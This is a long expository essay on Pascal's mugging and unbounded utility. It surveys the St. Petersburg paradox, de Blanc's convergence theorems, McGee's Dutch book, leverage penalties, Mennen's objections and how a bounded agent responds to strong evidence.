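Daniel Bernoulli responded to his cousin's game by arguing that money has diminishing value. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, each doubling of the prize adds only a constant amount of utility, and the game's expected utility is finite.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger argued that this repair was too specific. If the prizes grow as the exponential of an exponential, their logarithms grow exponentially, and the sum diverges again. Prizes can be chosen to make the sum diverge for any utility function without an upper limit, because the nth prize can always be made worth at least 2^n units of utility. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded.

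The physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, reject this conclusion. They point out that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone with logarithmic utility will never risk bankruptcy for a ticket, however fast its prizes grow. Such a person will pay at most their wealth plus the smallest prize. This fairly corrects the claim that logarithmic utility would make someone pay any price, but it doesn't help a player who has already won a prize and may swap it for a new ticket. The swap risks only the winnings, so it can't bankrupt the player, who will still prefer the new ticket to any prize.

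Peters and Gell-Mann also say that nobody needs to bound utility if money, like everything physical, comes in limited amounts. No casino could pay out 2^1000 dollars, but an agent can rely on this only if it is certain that there is a limit, or at least gives higher limits rapidly shrinking probabilities. An agent with a complexity prior does neither, and it can face a St. Petersburg game without a casino.

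### De Blanc's theorem

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves this for a simple kind of agent. The agent puts a whole number into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back, which its utility depends on. After trying a finite number of inputs, it gives positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results. These probabilities need not be computable, but a computable function must give a positive lower bound for each one. A complexity prior meets this condition because the length of a rule's program sets a minimum for the rule's probability.

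The utility function must be unbounded, and a computable unbounded function must lie below its absolute value. Any unbounded utility function that a computer could calculate qualifies automatically. De Blanc shows that the expected utility of every untried input is then undefined. The proof compares how fast probabilities can shrink with how fast utilities can grow:

1. List all computer programs in order. For each number j, let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for the input in question, leaving out programs that never finish.
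2. B outruns every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function F always stayed above B, one could write a program that works out its own place p in the list and prints F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption.
3. For each program on the list, build an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far. On any new input, this environment returns a result whose utility is at least as large as the number the program prints. Because the floor under utility is computable, a computer can find such a result, so the environment is itself computable and the agent gives it some probability.
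4. One over that probability is never more than some computable function of j. By step 2, B(j) exceeds that function infinitely often. So infinitely many environments have a probability times utility of at least 1 in absolute value.

A sum with infinitely many terms of that size does not converge. If utility is bounded, the sum always converges, because the probabilities add up to 1 and no utility exceeds the bound. So a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities under such a prior if and only if it is bounded.

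The complexity prior didn't penalize the mugger's googolplex enough to offset its size. The theorem shows that this problem extends beyond a few well-chosen numbers, because programs of modest length can print numbers too large for any computable penalty to offset.

It also changes the conclusion about the agent with linear value. The earlier calculation gave that agent an expected gain of 10^(10^100 − 20) lives from paying the mugger, but it included only one hypothesis. Once the agent considers every computable hypothesis, keeping the $5 and handing it over both have undefined expected utility, so the agent has no basis for deciding whether to pay.

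### Why more evidence does not restore convergence

An agent cannot rule out all the wild possibilities, however much experience it has. The environments in step 3 reproduce everything the agent has observed, and they depart from sensible theories only on inputs it has yet to try. If the agent runs a million more tests, the same construction produces a new family of environments that fit those results as well.

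*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. Each troublesome environment predicts the agent's past observations with certainty, so by Bayes' rule those observations cannot lower its probability. They usually raise it, because rival hypotheses that made wrong predictions lose probability. The terms that were too large before the evidence are therefore at least as large afterwards.

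If utility is unbounded above, every policy the agent might follow has infinite or undefined expected utility, whatever the agent has observed. If utility is also unbounded below, the expected utility is always undefined. So an agent could learn enough physics to assign nearly all its probability to the correct theory and still be unable to choose between two policies by their expected utilities, because the remaining probability, however small, is enough to make them infinite or undefined.

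De Blanc lists several ways out:

- Utility could depend on something other than the agent's own perceptions. He calls the assumption that it doesn't perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper, since it amounts to caring about one's perceptions of one's family and not about the family. Dropping it puts the agent outside the proof, but he thinks the argument may extend to some other utility functions too.
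- Utility could be uncomputable. An agent that valued only the complexity of what it perceives would have unbounded utility and finite expectations.
- The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, and leave out some computable environments altogether.
- Utility could be bounded, which he suggests may be the simplest approach.

Adopting an uncomputable utility function is of little use to someone who cares about lives. Lives can be counted, so a utility function that is linear in lives is computable, and the theorem applies to it. Shrinking the set of hypotheses is more promising, but an agent that gives a hypothesis zero probability can never learn that it is true. The agent in the story of the torn sky had the same defect.

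### McGee's bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one and that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Vann McGee devised one for agents with unbounded utility in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, present it as a street game. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers a series of bets on when that will happen. The amounts are in units of utility, and a blank means that the bet is off:

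| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −46 | 0.03125 |
| All the bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The series continues forever. Each loss is twice the one before plus 2, and each gain is twice the one before plus 3. (Bet 1 also loses 1 if tails never comes, which has probability zero.) Every bet has a positive expected value, since the gain is half as likely as the loss but more than twice as large. But whenever tails comes, the agent wins one bet and loses slightly more on the next. Someone who takes every bet is certain to lose 1, however the coin lands.

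The expected values in the last column add up to 2, but the whole package is worth −1. Suppose the agent stops after 20 bets. It has about one chance in a million of winning 3,145,725, and will almost certainly lose 1. Bet 21 cancels that jackpot and offers a bigger, less likely one. The positive value always comes from the last jackpot, and the infinite series has no last jackpot, so only the loss of 1 remains.

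*Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky's discussion of the puzzle, notes that the agent's utility only has to keep growing without limit, so that Ivan can always find a prize worth 45 units or 45 million. It needn't be linear in anything or ever reach infinity.

### Whether infinitely many bets matter

In a passage quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, McGee grants that nobody will ever face infinitely many bets and that for practical purposes nobody need worry. But he thinks it would be surprising if a standard of rationality were safe only because we make finitely many choices. A commenter on that post isn't persuaded, and points to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 and so on, which goes to plus infinity if one pairs the terms one way and to minus infinity if one pairs them another way. Mathematicians concluded from this that some series don't converge, not that there is a largest number.

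Arntzenius and colleagues give a more developed answer, using the example of an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Each further piece leaves her better off, whatever else she takes, but taking every piece is a disaster. They conclude that in infinite cases, a rational overall plan need not include the better option in every decision. Someone who decides on all of Ivan's bets at once should pick a good combination, such as the first twenty. Someone who has to decide one bet at a time, and can't bind their future self, may end up ruined, but on this view they are unlucky rather than irrational.

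In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) examine solutions of this kind, including binding. They conclude that if these solutions fail, the whole practice of inferring irrationality from a sure loss is at fault.

Yudkowsky adds that a bound doesn't prevent the problem. If nothing can be worth more than $1 to an agent, someone can offer it $0.75 tomorrow in place of $0.50 today, then $0.875 the day after in place of the $0.75, and so on. Each trade is an improvement, but an agent that accepts them all never collects anything.

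This shows that bounded agents also have trouble with endless decisions, but not the kind that McGee's game causes. Eve and the patient trader do badly because they never stop. In McGee's game, the outcome is settled after finitely many bets, since only two of them count once tails has come up. When outcomes settle like this, a bounded agent's expected utility for the first m bets approaches that of the whole series as m grows. If every further bet improves the package, the whole package is therefore better than refusing and can't be a sure loss, so McGee's construction works only against unbounded utility.

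Lin's case avoids the objection about infinity more directly. She gets one offer and learns one fact, and only the list of possible coin results is infinite. Russell and Isaacs argue that questions with infinitely many possible answers are entirely normal. For example, someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything that might be outside.

### What the axioms imply

Kosonen remarks that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require a bound. This is true of one famous set of axioms, but not of the set John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944. They took probabilities as given and considered only lotteries with finitely many possible prizes. They proved that anyone whose preferences among such lotteries meet a few conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. The utility function may be unbounded, because a St. Petersburg game has infinitely many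 possible prizes and so is not one of these lotteries. Because the theorem covers only finite lotteries, it does not guarantee that the function correctly ranks gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms cover such gambles. Under one of them, which extends the sure-thing idea, an act that is better than every possible outcome of another act is, roughly, at least as good as that act. This leads to a contradiction if there is a St. Petersburg ticket and an improved ticket on the same coin flips that pays slightly more when the first flip is heads. The plain ticket is better than any finite prize, so it is better than every outcome of the improved ticket, and the axiom makes it at least as good as the improved ticket. But the improved ticket never pays less and sometimes pays more, so Savage's other axioms make it strictly better. The contradiction disappears only if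 no such ticket can exist, and if utility were unbounded, someone could always construct one.

A defender of unbounded utility could keep to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and say nothing about gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. That is a serious limitation if, as de Blanc assumes, an agent's ordinary uncertainty covers infinitely many outcomes.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on artificial intelligence, removes utility numbers from the argument altogether in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. Start with a baseline outcome, "nothing", and an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that an even chance of the next prize or nothing is always better than the current prize for certain. Lottery L offers the first prize with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. Now replace every prize in L with an even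 chance of the next prize or nothing, and call the result M:

| | Nothing | Prize 1 | Prize 2 | Prize 3 | Prize 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery L | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Lottery M | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Every replacement was an improvement, so M should be better than L. But the table shows that M is L with the first prize taken away, so M should be worse. An agent with these preferences must either rank M both above and below L or deny that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole.

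The argument never calculates an expected utility, so nobody can avoid its conclusion by finding a better way to add up infinite sums. Russell and Isaacs reach a similar conclusion by arguing that whatever value we give the St. Petersburg ticket, even an infinite one, a sure outcome with that value would be either better or worse than the ticket.

They don't think this establishes a bound in the usual sense, however. Their principle rules out an endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. It allows some things to be infinitely better than others, as long as the levels of importance don't rise without end. Someone might consistently prefer any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park, although no bounded scale of ordinary numbers could represent that preference. This exception does little to defend linear value,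 since no finite number of lives is infinitely better than another, and the series 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is forbidden.

Russell and Isaacs are not sure what to make of their own result. McGee himself complained that if utility is bounded, there is some future date for which one should give up a thousand years of utter happiness beginning on that date in exchange for a Snickers bar today. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance above zero of extending his life, provided the extension was long enough. His preferences look perfectly coherent, and they require unbounded utility. Russell and Isaacs think the Snickers preference seems weird and Methuselah's seems fine, but everything that happened to Lin could also happen to Methuselah.

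### Priors that keep the sums finite

The strongest reply to all these results is that unbounded utility causes trouble only when combined with probabilities that let the sums diverge. A commenter on Christiano's post makes this argument, and another on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives an example. Suppose each planet in the universe is worth one unit of utility, and the probability that there are exactly n planets is 2^-n. Utility has no upper limit, but its expected value is 2.

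Such an agent can also learn without running into Lin's problem. If it observes something that had a probability of one in a thousand, no hypothesis can become more than a thousand times as probable as it was, so a finite expected utility stays finite. Suppose the nth prize is worth 2^n and has a probability proportional to 3^-n. To turn these probabilities into those of a St. Petersburg game, evidence would have to favour each prize over the one before it by a factor of 3/2, without end. No observation with a nonzero prior probability can do that. An agent that starts with convergent expectations will therefore never come to believe that it holds a St. Petersburg ticket, and it can reasonably leave such a ticket unranked.

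This answers the charge of incoherence, but *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects that it takes a very strange prior to penalise large things this way. The prior in the planet example is certainly too harsh, since it gives a probability of about 10^-301 to there being at least a thousand planets, and astronomers have already found more than a thousand. A gentler prior would be enough. If the probability of n planets falls as 1/n³, the expected number is still finite, and the prior probability of at least a thousand planets is about four in ten million.

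But even the gentle rule has to apply to every number, including those with short descriptions. It gives a googolplex of planets a probability of one over a googolplex cubed, while a complexity prior gives it about as much probability as any other idea that fits in a dozen characters. So anyone who adopts this rule has to abandon or correct the complexity prior, and needs a principled reason to think that large stakes are improbable just because they are large. The leverage penalty is one attempt to provide such a reason. Convergence also doesn't guarantee sensible choices, since nearly all of a finite total can still come from very improbable outcomes.

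## Penalising belief in large stakes, and the evidence this shuts out

Someone who keeps a linear value function can refuse the mugger by treating large promises as unlikely to be kept, but it is hard to find a reason for doing so other than reluctance to hand over the $5.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, show the difficulty in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Their Pascal says that if the mugger promises x days of bliss, the chance of receiving them is 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000), so no single promise is worth his wallet. He also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising x days is 1 in 2^x. The mugger then introduces his boss. Whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues will silently promise the same. This cancels Pascal's 1 in 2^x, so each very large possible promise adds nearly a millionth of a day to the bliss Pascal should expect, and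 the total grows without limit. It still does if he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is crazy. Pascal can make the total finite again by letting his probabilities fall exponentially, but he admits that he has no independent reason for the new function.

*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?*, a post from 2015, tries to justify the penalty by our ignorance. Nobody knows how big the mugger's home world is, and a standard way to represent ignorance about a scale is to give size n a weight proportional to 1/n. The post adds that simulating a world of size n takes memory proportional to n, so the world is complex even when n is easy to name. But a complexity prior takes no account of memory. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also proposes a linear prior, which would bound the agent's losses. Yudkowsky thinks the best rationale for a penalty comes from the economist Robin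 Hanson.

### Why great leverage has to be rare

According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Pascal's Mugging*, Hanson suggested penalising hypotheses that put us in a surprisingly unique position to affect many people who cannot affect us in the same way. If one person decides the fate of N others, only about one inhabitant in N can be that person. Someone who knows only that they live in such a world should therefore give themselves about a 1/N chance of being the one who decides.

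*Pascal's Muggle* generalises this to shared responsibility. Suppose at most 10 people can be jointly responsible for any event, and at most 10 events can settle how any one person's life goes. Then at most 100 others can have decisive influence over each person, so a world of M people contains at most 100M such relationships. Anyone with decisive influence over X people accounts for X of these relationships, so at most 100M/X people can have that much influence. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them, regardless of the size of the population.

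The factor of 100 hardly matters at these scales. In the running example, the bare offer had a probability of 10^-20 however many lives the mugger promised. The leverage penalty lowers this to 10^-20/N for a promise of N lives, so the expected gain is 10^-20 of a life whatever N is. The agent therefore keeps its $5, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

The penalty has to be combined with a complexity prior and cannot replace it. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a promise of 3^^^3 lives a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3. Paying $5 then saves one life in expectation, which is a bargain. The person also has to consider a 1/N chance of saving N lives for every other N, and each of these adds one expected life, so the total grows without limit. If each hypothesis is also penalised for its complexity, the total converges, because the complexity weights add up to at most 1.

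A penalty based on the number of people affected misses some offers. Bostrom's mugger promised happy days to Pascal himself, so Pascal had no leverage over anyone else. The penalty would also miss an offer of paperclips to an agent that valued them. Yudkowsky suggests counting causal nodes (the separate points in the network of causes and effects) instead of people. A randomly chosen node is very unlikely to have a unique influence over 3^^^3 others, whether they make up people, paperclips or later moments in one long life.

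One reader of his post proposed a case in which great leverage is common. A Matrix Lord (someone who runs our world as a simulation) runs a googolplex simulations one after another. In each, he offers a few people the chance to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in every later simulation. Perhaps one person in a billion can therefore affect a huge number of others, and the limit of 100 doesn't apply because a speck is too small to count as settling anyone's fate. But if most people refuse, each later simulation receives a speck for every earlier refusal. Its inhabitants would soon be buried in dust, and one speck fewer would make no difference to them. Great leverage therefore still seems to be rare in this case, as long as there is a limit to how much can happen to each person.

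### What the Muggle cannot learn

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the person who refuses to pay under the torn sky is applying the leverage penalty. He is willing to believe that the stranger is a Matrix Lord, but he can't believe that paying the stranger will save a googolplex people.

A few days later, a colleague at his physics institute brings him simple equations that exactly fit petabytes of telescope data on dark energy. He rejects them. If they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to support about a googolplex people, who would never exist if humanity destroyed itself first. Everyone alive today would then have enormous leverage, which the penalty makes too improbable to believe. This half of the dialogue seems to me the more damaging one, because nobody in it is making promises, and the Muggle rejects a well-supported physical theory because of what people might someday do with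 it.

Whether evidence can overcome the penalty depends on the size of the stakes. Yudkowsky considers the hypothesis that the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived will determine the fate of about 10^80 future centuries of life. Allowing ten decisive events for each life, the prior is 10^11 × 10 / 10^80, or 10^-68. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so reaching even odds takes about 226 bits:

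| Hypothesis | Prior under the leverage penalty | Bits of evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| You are one of 10^11 humans who determine the fate of 10^80 life-centuries | 10^-68 | 226 |
| You are one of the 10^4 humans who contribute most to this | 10^-75 | 249 |
| You determine the fate of a googolplex people | 1 over a googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 |

Yudkowsky estimates that the visual system passes on about a megabit per second. Looking around a room gives you experiences that, at face value, only an Earthling would have, which is enough evidence to overcome a prior of 10^-68. Once you know you are an Earthling, most of the improbability of influencing the future is gone. Believing you are one of the 10^4 most important contributors takes only another 23 bits of evidence.

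Over a century, a megabit of evidence per second comes to about 3 × 10^15 bits, far less than a googol. More bandwidth would not help much, since every observation has some chance of being an error. The neurons in your brain could rearrange themselves by accident and produce the same experience, with a probability far greater than one in a googolplex. A universe with a googolplex people might also contain many who are hallucinating that they can save the rest. Under the penalty, you can therefore believe in your own leverage only if your experiences are at least as rare as the position they seem to put you in.

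*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* denies that penalising belief in large stakes shuts out evidence. If a machine picks a random whole number up to 3^^^^3 and displays a 7, you believe it picked 7, although the prior probability was 1/3^^^^3, because evidence can be as improbable as the hypothesis it supports. A commenter replies that you should be almost certain you have misunderstood the machine or misread the display, because the chance that random noise in your head would make you see a 7 is far higher than 1/3^^^^3. I think the commenter is right about belief. But the post's author also answers that the theory that you are seeing noise doesn't usually recommend any particular action, so you might act on the evidence without believing it.

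### Paying without believing

In Yudkowsky's first repair, the agent gives the promise of 3^^^3 lives a probability of 1/3^^^3 before the sky opens. Seeing the sky open has a likelihood ratio of at least a billion, which raises the probability to at least 10^9/3^^^3. Multiplying this by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected gain of at least a billion lives, so the agent pays the mugger $5 while telling him that he is almost certainly lying.

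The size of the promise cancels again, so the agent responds only to the strength of the evidence. It would value the offer at a billion lives whether the mugger had promised a googolplex lives or 3^^^^3. This response is much better than the Muggle's, and it comes from ordinary updating.

The figure of a billion lives depends on using the leverage penalty alone, but Yudkowsky's argument also requires a complexity penalty. With both, the standing example starts at 10^-20 of a life and rises to 10^-8 of a life after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10^12. That is worth a two-hundredth of a cent, so the agent still refuses to pay $5 and would need evidence 100,000 times stronger to agree. The agent does update on what it sees, but even a torn sky may not change its decision.

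Yudkowsky calls this line of reasoning "a bit suspicious" and is nervous about paying for a 10^9/3^^^3 chance of doing any good. An agent with linear value has no reason to be nervous, because to it a large enough prize makes up for any probability, however small.

Alex Mennen, a LessWrong contributor who argues that utility is bounded, uses a side bet to show what is odd about the agent's beliefs. After opening the sky, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the lives, then some unlikely proposition X is also true. You will later be able to bet on X with someone else. Mennen expects that most people would be confused and cautious, but would think they had learned something about X and would bet on it at good enough odds.

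Suppose X initially had a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the bookmaker offers 500 to 1. Someone who now gives the mugger's whole story a 1% chance should raise the probability of X to about 1.1%, and can expect to make about $4.50 for every dollar staked. The agent with the leverage penalty still gives X a probability of almost exactly 1 in 1,000, so it turns down the bet. It has just paid the mugger because the enormous stakes made up for the tiny probability it gives his story. But in every choice with ordinary stakes, nothing makes up for that tiny probability, so the agent treats the story as false.

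A defender could reply that the agent can still believe most of what the mugger has shown. Someone who can tear open the sky might well know about X, even if he is exaggerating the number of lives by a factor of 3^^^3. If he controls 10^20 lives, the penalty is only 10^-20, which good evidence can overcome. Willingness to bet on X might reflect trust in a more modest claim like this. The reply is weaker if X is true only when the mugger's exact claim is true, but then it is less obvious that a sensible person would take the bet. The side bet shows that the penalised agent does not believe the mugger, but not that anyone ought to believe his exact number.

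### Giving up the prior after a shock

In the second repair, the reasoner also refuses to pay at first and accepts that this implies a probability of about 1/3^^^3. Yudkowsky imagines that when the sky opens, he would pay the $5, offer another $20 for some further requests, and listen carefully to an explanation of why his prior was wrong. He abandons the old prior instead of multiplying it by the likelihood ratio.

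He argues that good priors should almost never lead to such a shock. If you give something a probability of 10^-100 and then see evidence that favours it by 10^10 to 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 10^-90. But a well-calibrated person shouldn't expect to meet evidence that misleading until they are about ten billion days old. It is much more likely that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that 10^-100 was a mistake.

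Yudkowsky admits that this is logically incoherent, but he thinks a reasoner with limited computing power can't avoid some incoherence. Suppose someone asks whether theorem X follows from axioms you believe. You have no idea, so you answer 50%. Then they show you a lemma, Y, which seems to follow from the axioms and to imply X. You now give "X and Y" a probability of 90%, higher than you gave X alone. This isn't a foolish mistake, because you hadn't worked out what your axioms implied when you gave your first answer.

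The mugger in the dialogue argues that if strong evidence would persuade you, you must already give his story a probability that isn't absurdly small, so you should pay him now. Yudkowsky answers that the mugger has to produce the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it.

Mennen's second objection, which supports the mugger, relies on a limit on how often good evidence can raise a probability. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of p, and consider every future in which evidence justifiably raises its probability to r or more. If the agent is well calibrated, the hypothesis is true in at least a fraction r of those futures. So r times the chance of reaching one of them cannot exceed p, which means the chance is at most p/r. Someone who starts with a probability of 1/3^^^3 has at most a 10^15/3^^^3 chance of ever justifiably reaching 10^-15.

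This makes it hard to keep the tiny prior while promising to abandon it if the evidence arrives. Suppose you would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest if you saw the sky open, and the chance of seeing this is 10^-12. Your present probability that the mugger is honest should then be at least the product of the two, 10^-15. With linear value, that is easily enough to make you pay on the bare offer. The same calculation applies to the standing example, where a 10^-12 chance of seeing the evidence and a posterior of 10^-8 give the 10^-20 assigned to the bare offer.

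Mennen also thinks the comparison with the theorem fails. With a theorem, you change your mind as soon as you think of the lemma. Likewise, you should change your mind as soon as you think through what you would believe if you saw the sky torn open, and anyone who has done so evidently had enough computing power. Yudkowsky also argues that he must give most hypotheses minute probabilities so that they all add up to 1. But a complexity prior already adds up to 1 without giving easily described hypotheses probabilities as small as 1/3^^^3. Yudkowsky puts an upper limit of 10^(10^26) on the likelihood ratio of any evidence that could enter a human brain in a century. A person could never consider that many separate hypotheses, so Mennen suggests that no empirical hypothesis should have a probability below about one in 10^(10^26).

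A defender can deny that a posterior of 1 in 1,000 would be justified. The limit applies only to justified beliefs, and a frightened person who sees the sky tear open might be wrong. But this saves the tiny prior only by returning to the Muggle's position. A better reply is that the limit assumes a reasoner who knows everything that follows from their own beliefs. Evidence can reveal that an argument was faulty in a way nobody had thought of, and there is no agreed theory of how to assign probabilities to one's own errors of reasoning. This makes it reasonable to revise the prior after a shock. It gives much less support to an exact figure of 1/3^^^3 beforehand, because a person who expects to make such errors has a reason to be less confident now.

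A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* makes the same point without relying on future evidence. If there is one chance in a billion that the argument for the penalty is mistaken, the bare offer still has a probability of at least 10^-29, and a googolplex lives outweigh that as easily as they outweighed 10^-20. The post's author complains that by this standard any gibberish containing 3^^^^3 would count as a mugging. He may be right, but an agent with linear value still needs to explain where the reasoning goes wrong.

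### When every copy faces the same choice

Hanson's argument relies on it being improbable that you are the one person with leverage. Mennen's third objection describes a world where this coincidence plays no part. There are 3^^^3 copies of you, and a Matrix Lord disguised as an ordinary man approaches one of them. He gives no evidence of his powers, and if that copy refuses to pay him $5, he kills all the others. None of the others experiences anything like his visit.

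Mennen applies updateless decision theory to the choice. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. All the copies reason alike, so they all follow the same policy. If that policy is to refuse, the others die whichever copy the Matrix Lord visits. The hypothesis therefore doesn't require anyone to be in a special position by luck, so there is nothing to penalise, and its probability stays far above 1/3^^^3.

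Defenders of the penalty answered that a policy of paying also loses money to frauds. Suppose there are N copies, the chance that one of them meets a genuine Matrix Lord is 10^-30, and one copy in 10^10 meets a fraud who tells the same story. A policy of paying saves 10^-30 × N lives in expectation, but the frauds collect $5 from each of N/10^10 copies, which at $5,000 per life could have saved 10^-13 × N lives. N cancels, and because the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, the copies should refuse.

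Dividing the expected lives saved by the number of copies who pay gives 10^-20 of a life per payment, the same figure the leverage penalty gave for the bare offer. If the genuine Matrix Lord opens the sky, and frauds can do so only once in 10^12 attempts, the figure rises to 10^-8, again the same as under the penalty. So this answer meets the objection and also reaches the penalty's results by counting consequences, without assuming that any particular copy should doubt its own importance.

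In *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, Mennen accepts this point but argues that the counting can't stop there. Consider a world with N² copies, in which N of them meet genuine Matrix Lords who each control N others. Paying now saves N² lives, which far outweighs the cost of the frauds in a world with only N copies. The defender can then add frauds to the world of N² copies, and Mennen can move on to a world of N³. The exchange never settles, just as the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … never converges. Mennen concludes that we can't use linear value to decide whether to pay the mugger, because the expected number of people is infinite and the expected utilities don't converge.

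A defender can make the series converge by adopting a prior on which the expected population is finite. The rarity of leverage gives no reason to adopt that prior, because few people in a large world can be important even if large worlds are probable.

The other way to stop the series is to deny that a world should count for more because it contains more copies of you. On the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random member of some group within each possible world, and a world isn't more probable for having more people. With a suitable choice of group, the chance that the mugger is honest is then about 1/3^^^3. On the rival self-indication assumption, worlds with more people in your position are proportionally more probable, and the chance is undefined if the expected population is infinite.

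Mennen argues that an agent with linear value must act as self-indication recommends when it chooses a policy. Suppose a world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone in it can bet on the number. A policy of betting on two wins twice if it is right and loses once if it is wrong. Someone who counts everybody's winnings equally should therefore accept odds of up to 2:1, as if the larger world were twice as probable. Linear value thus gives larger worlds the extra weight that the defender needs to avoid.

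The series also stops if there is only a fixed amount of importance to share out. Yudkowsky suggests such a picture to show that the leverage and complexity penalties are at least consistent with each other. In it, every computable universe exists and gets a share of reality that shrinks with its complexity, and each universe divides its share among its causal nodes. In a universe with 3^^^3 nodes, each node gets 1/3^^^3 of that universe's share. He calls this share "magical reality fluid" to show how confused he is about it, and he describes the whole problem as wide open.

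Mennen agrees that linear value becomes much more workable if the worth of an experience depends on its share of a finite total. An agent that thinks its share is 10^-100 can infer that nobody controls more than 10^100 times as much. A mugger who claims to control 3^^^3 times as much is therefore claiming that the agent's share is far smaller than it thought. But if there is a limit to how good each experience can be, no outcome can be worth more than a fixed amount, so this agent's utility is bounded. Mennen sees no strong reason to think that such shares exist in nature, and doesn't see why anyone should care more about an experience in one place than in another if people made the shares up.

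## What a bounded agent does when strong evidence arrives

Unlike the leverage penalty, a bound does not change the agent's probabilities. A bounded agent that refuses the bare offer at any stakes still pays after the sky tears open, whereas the Muggle keeps refusing.

### The evidenced offer

In the running example, the strong evidence raises the probability that the mugger is honest from 10^-20 to about 10^-8. That is 100,000 times the threshold of 10^-13 at which an agent with K = 10^10 pays $5. This agent values a googolplex lives at almost exactly 10^10, so the offer is now worth 10^-8 × 10^10 = 100 lives. The agent pays the $5 and would have paid up to half a million dollars.

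| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Probability that the mugger is honest | What the offer is worth, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the bare offer) | 10^-20 | 10^-10 |
| 10^7 | 10^-13 | 0.001 |
| 10^12 | 10^-8 | 100 |
| 10^20 | 1/2 | 5 × 10^9 |
| 10^30 | all but certain | just under 10^10 |

The offer's value rises in step with the evidence until the probability gets close to 1, and the mugger can't speed this up by naming a bigger number. The agent reaches even odds after about 66 bits of evidence, whereas under the leverage penalty it would need more than a googol bits.

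The bounded agent's probability for the mugger's story doesn't depend on how much good the story promises, so the agent can use the same probability in any other choice, including Mennen's side bet. The agent also has no reason to reject the equations that the Muggle's colleague brings him, or the possibility of googolplex descendants that follows from them.

Its choices over time fit together as well. Suppose a genuine Matrix Lord always opens the sky and a fraud manages it once in 10^12 attempts. Before it meets anyone, the agent can compare three policies:

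| Policy | Expected gain per stranger, in lives |
|---|---|
| Never pay | 0 |
| Always pay | 10^-10 − 0.001 |
| Pay only if the sky opens | 10^-10 − 10^-15 |

The agent's best policy is to pay only if the sky opens, and it follows that policy when the time comes. Nothing it sees makes it regret the plan. Unlike Lin, it never pays to avoid free information, because its expected utilities are always finite. The charge that a bounded agent ignores evidence is therefore false.

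### How little evidence the mugger needs

The agent will pay $5 once the mugger's story is 10^7 times more probable than it was on the bare offer, which takes only about 23 bits of evidence. In a forum post about how common strong evidence is, Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best about one to a million, but once he has said so, the listener would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license has that name on it. Hearing two words has moved the odds by a factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits. Evidence that strong would raise the probability of the mugger's story to 2 × 10^-13, and the agent would pay up to $10.

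The mugger can't get 24 bits just by announcing that he is a Matrix Lord. People rarely lie about their names, but a fraud would make the same announcement as a real Matrix Lord. Even a spectacular display may be weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that it is dreaming, drugged, or watching a very good conjuror, the likelihood ratio can't be more than a million. The probability then stays at or below 10^-14, so the agent keeps its $5.

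Choosing K doesn't determine which of these estimates is right or which prior the agent should start from. Suppose three agents set K at 10^10, watch the same sky open and agree that the likelihood ratio is 10^12. The agent with a prior of 10^-30 ends at 10^-18 and refuses to pay. The agent with a prior of 10^-20 pays, and the agent with a prior of 10^-12 had already paid on the bare offer, before the sky opened.

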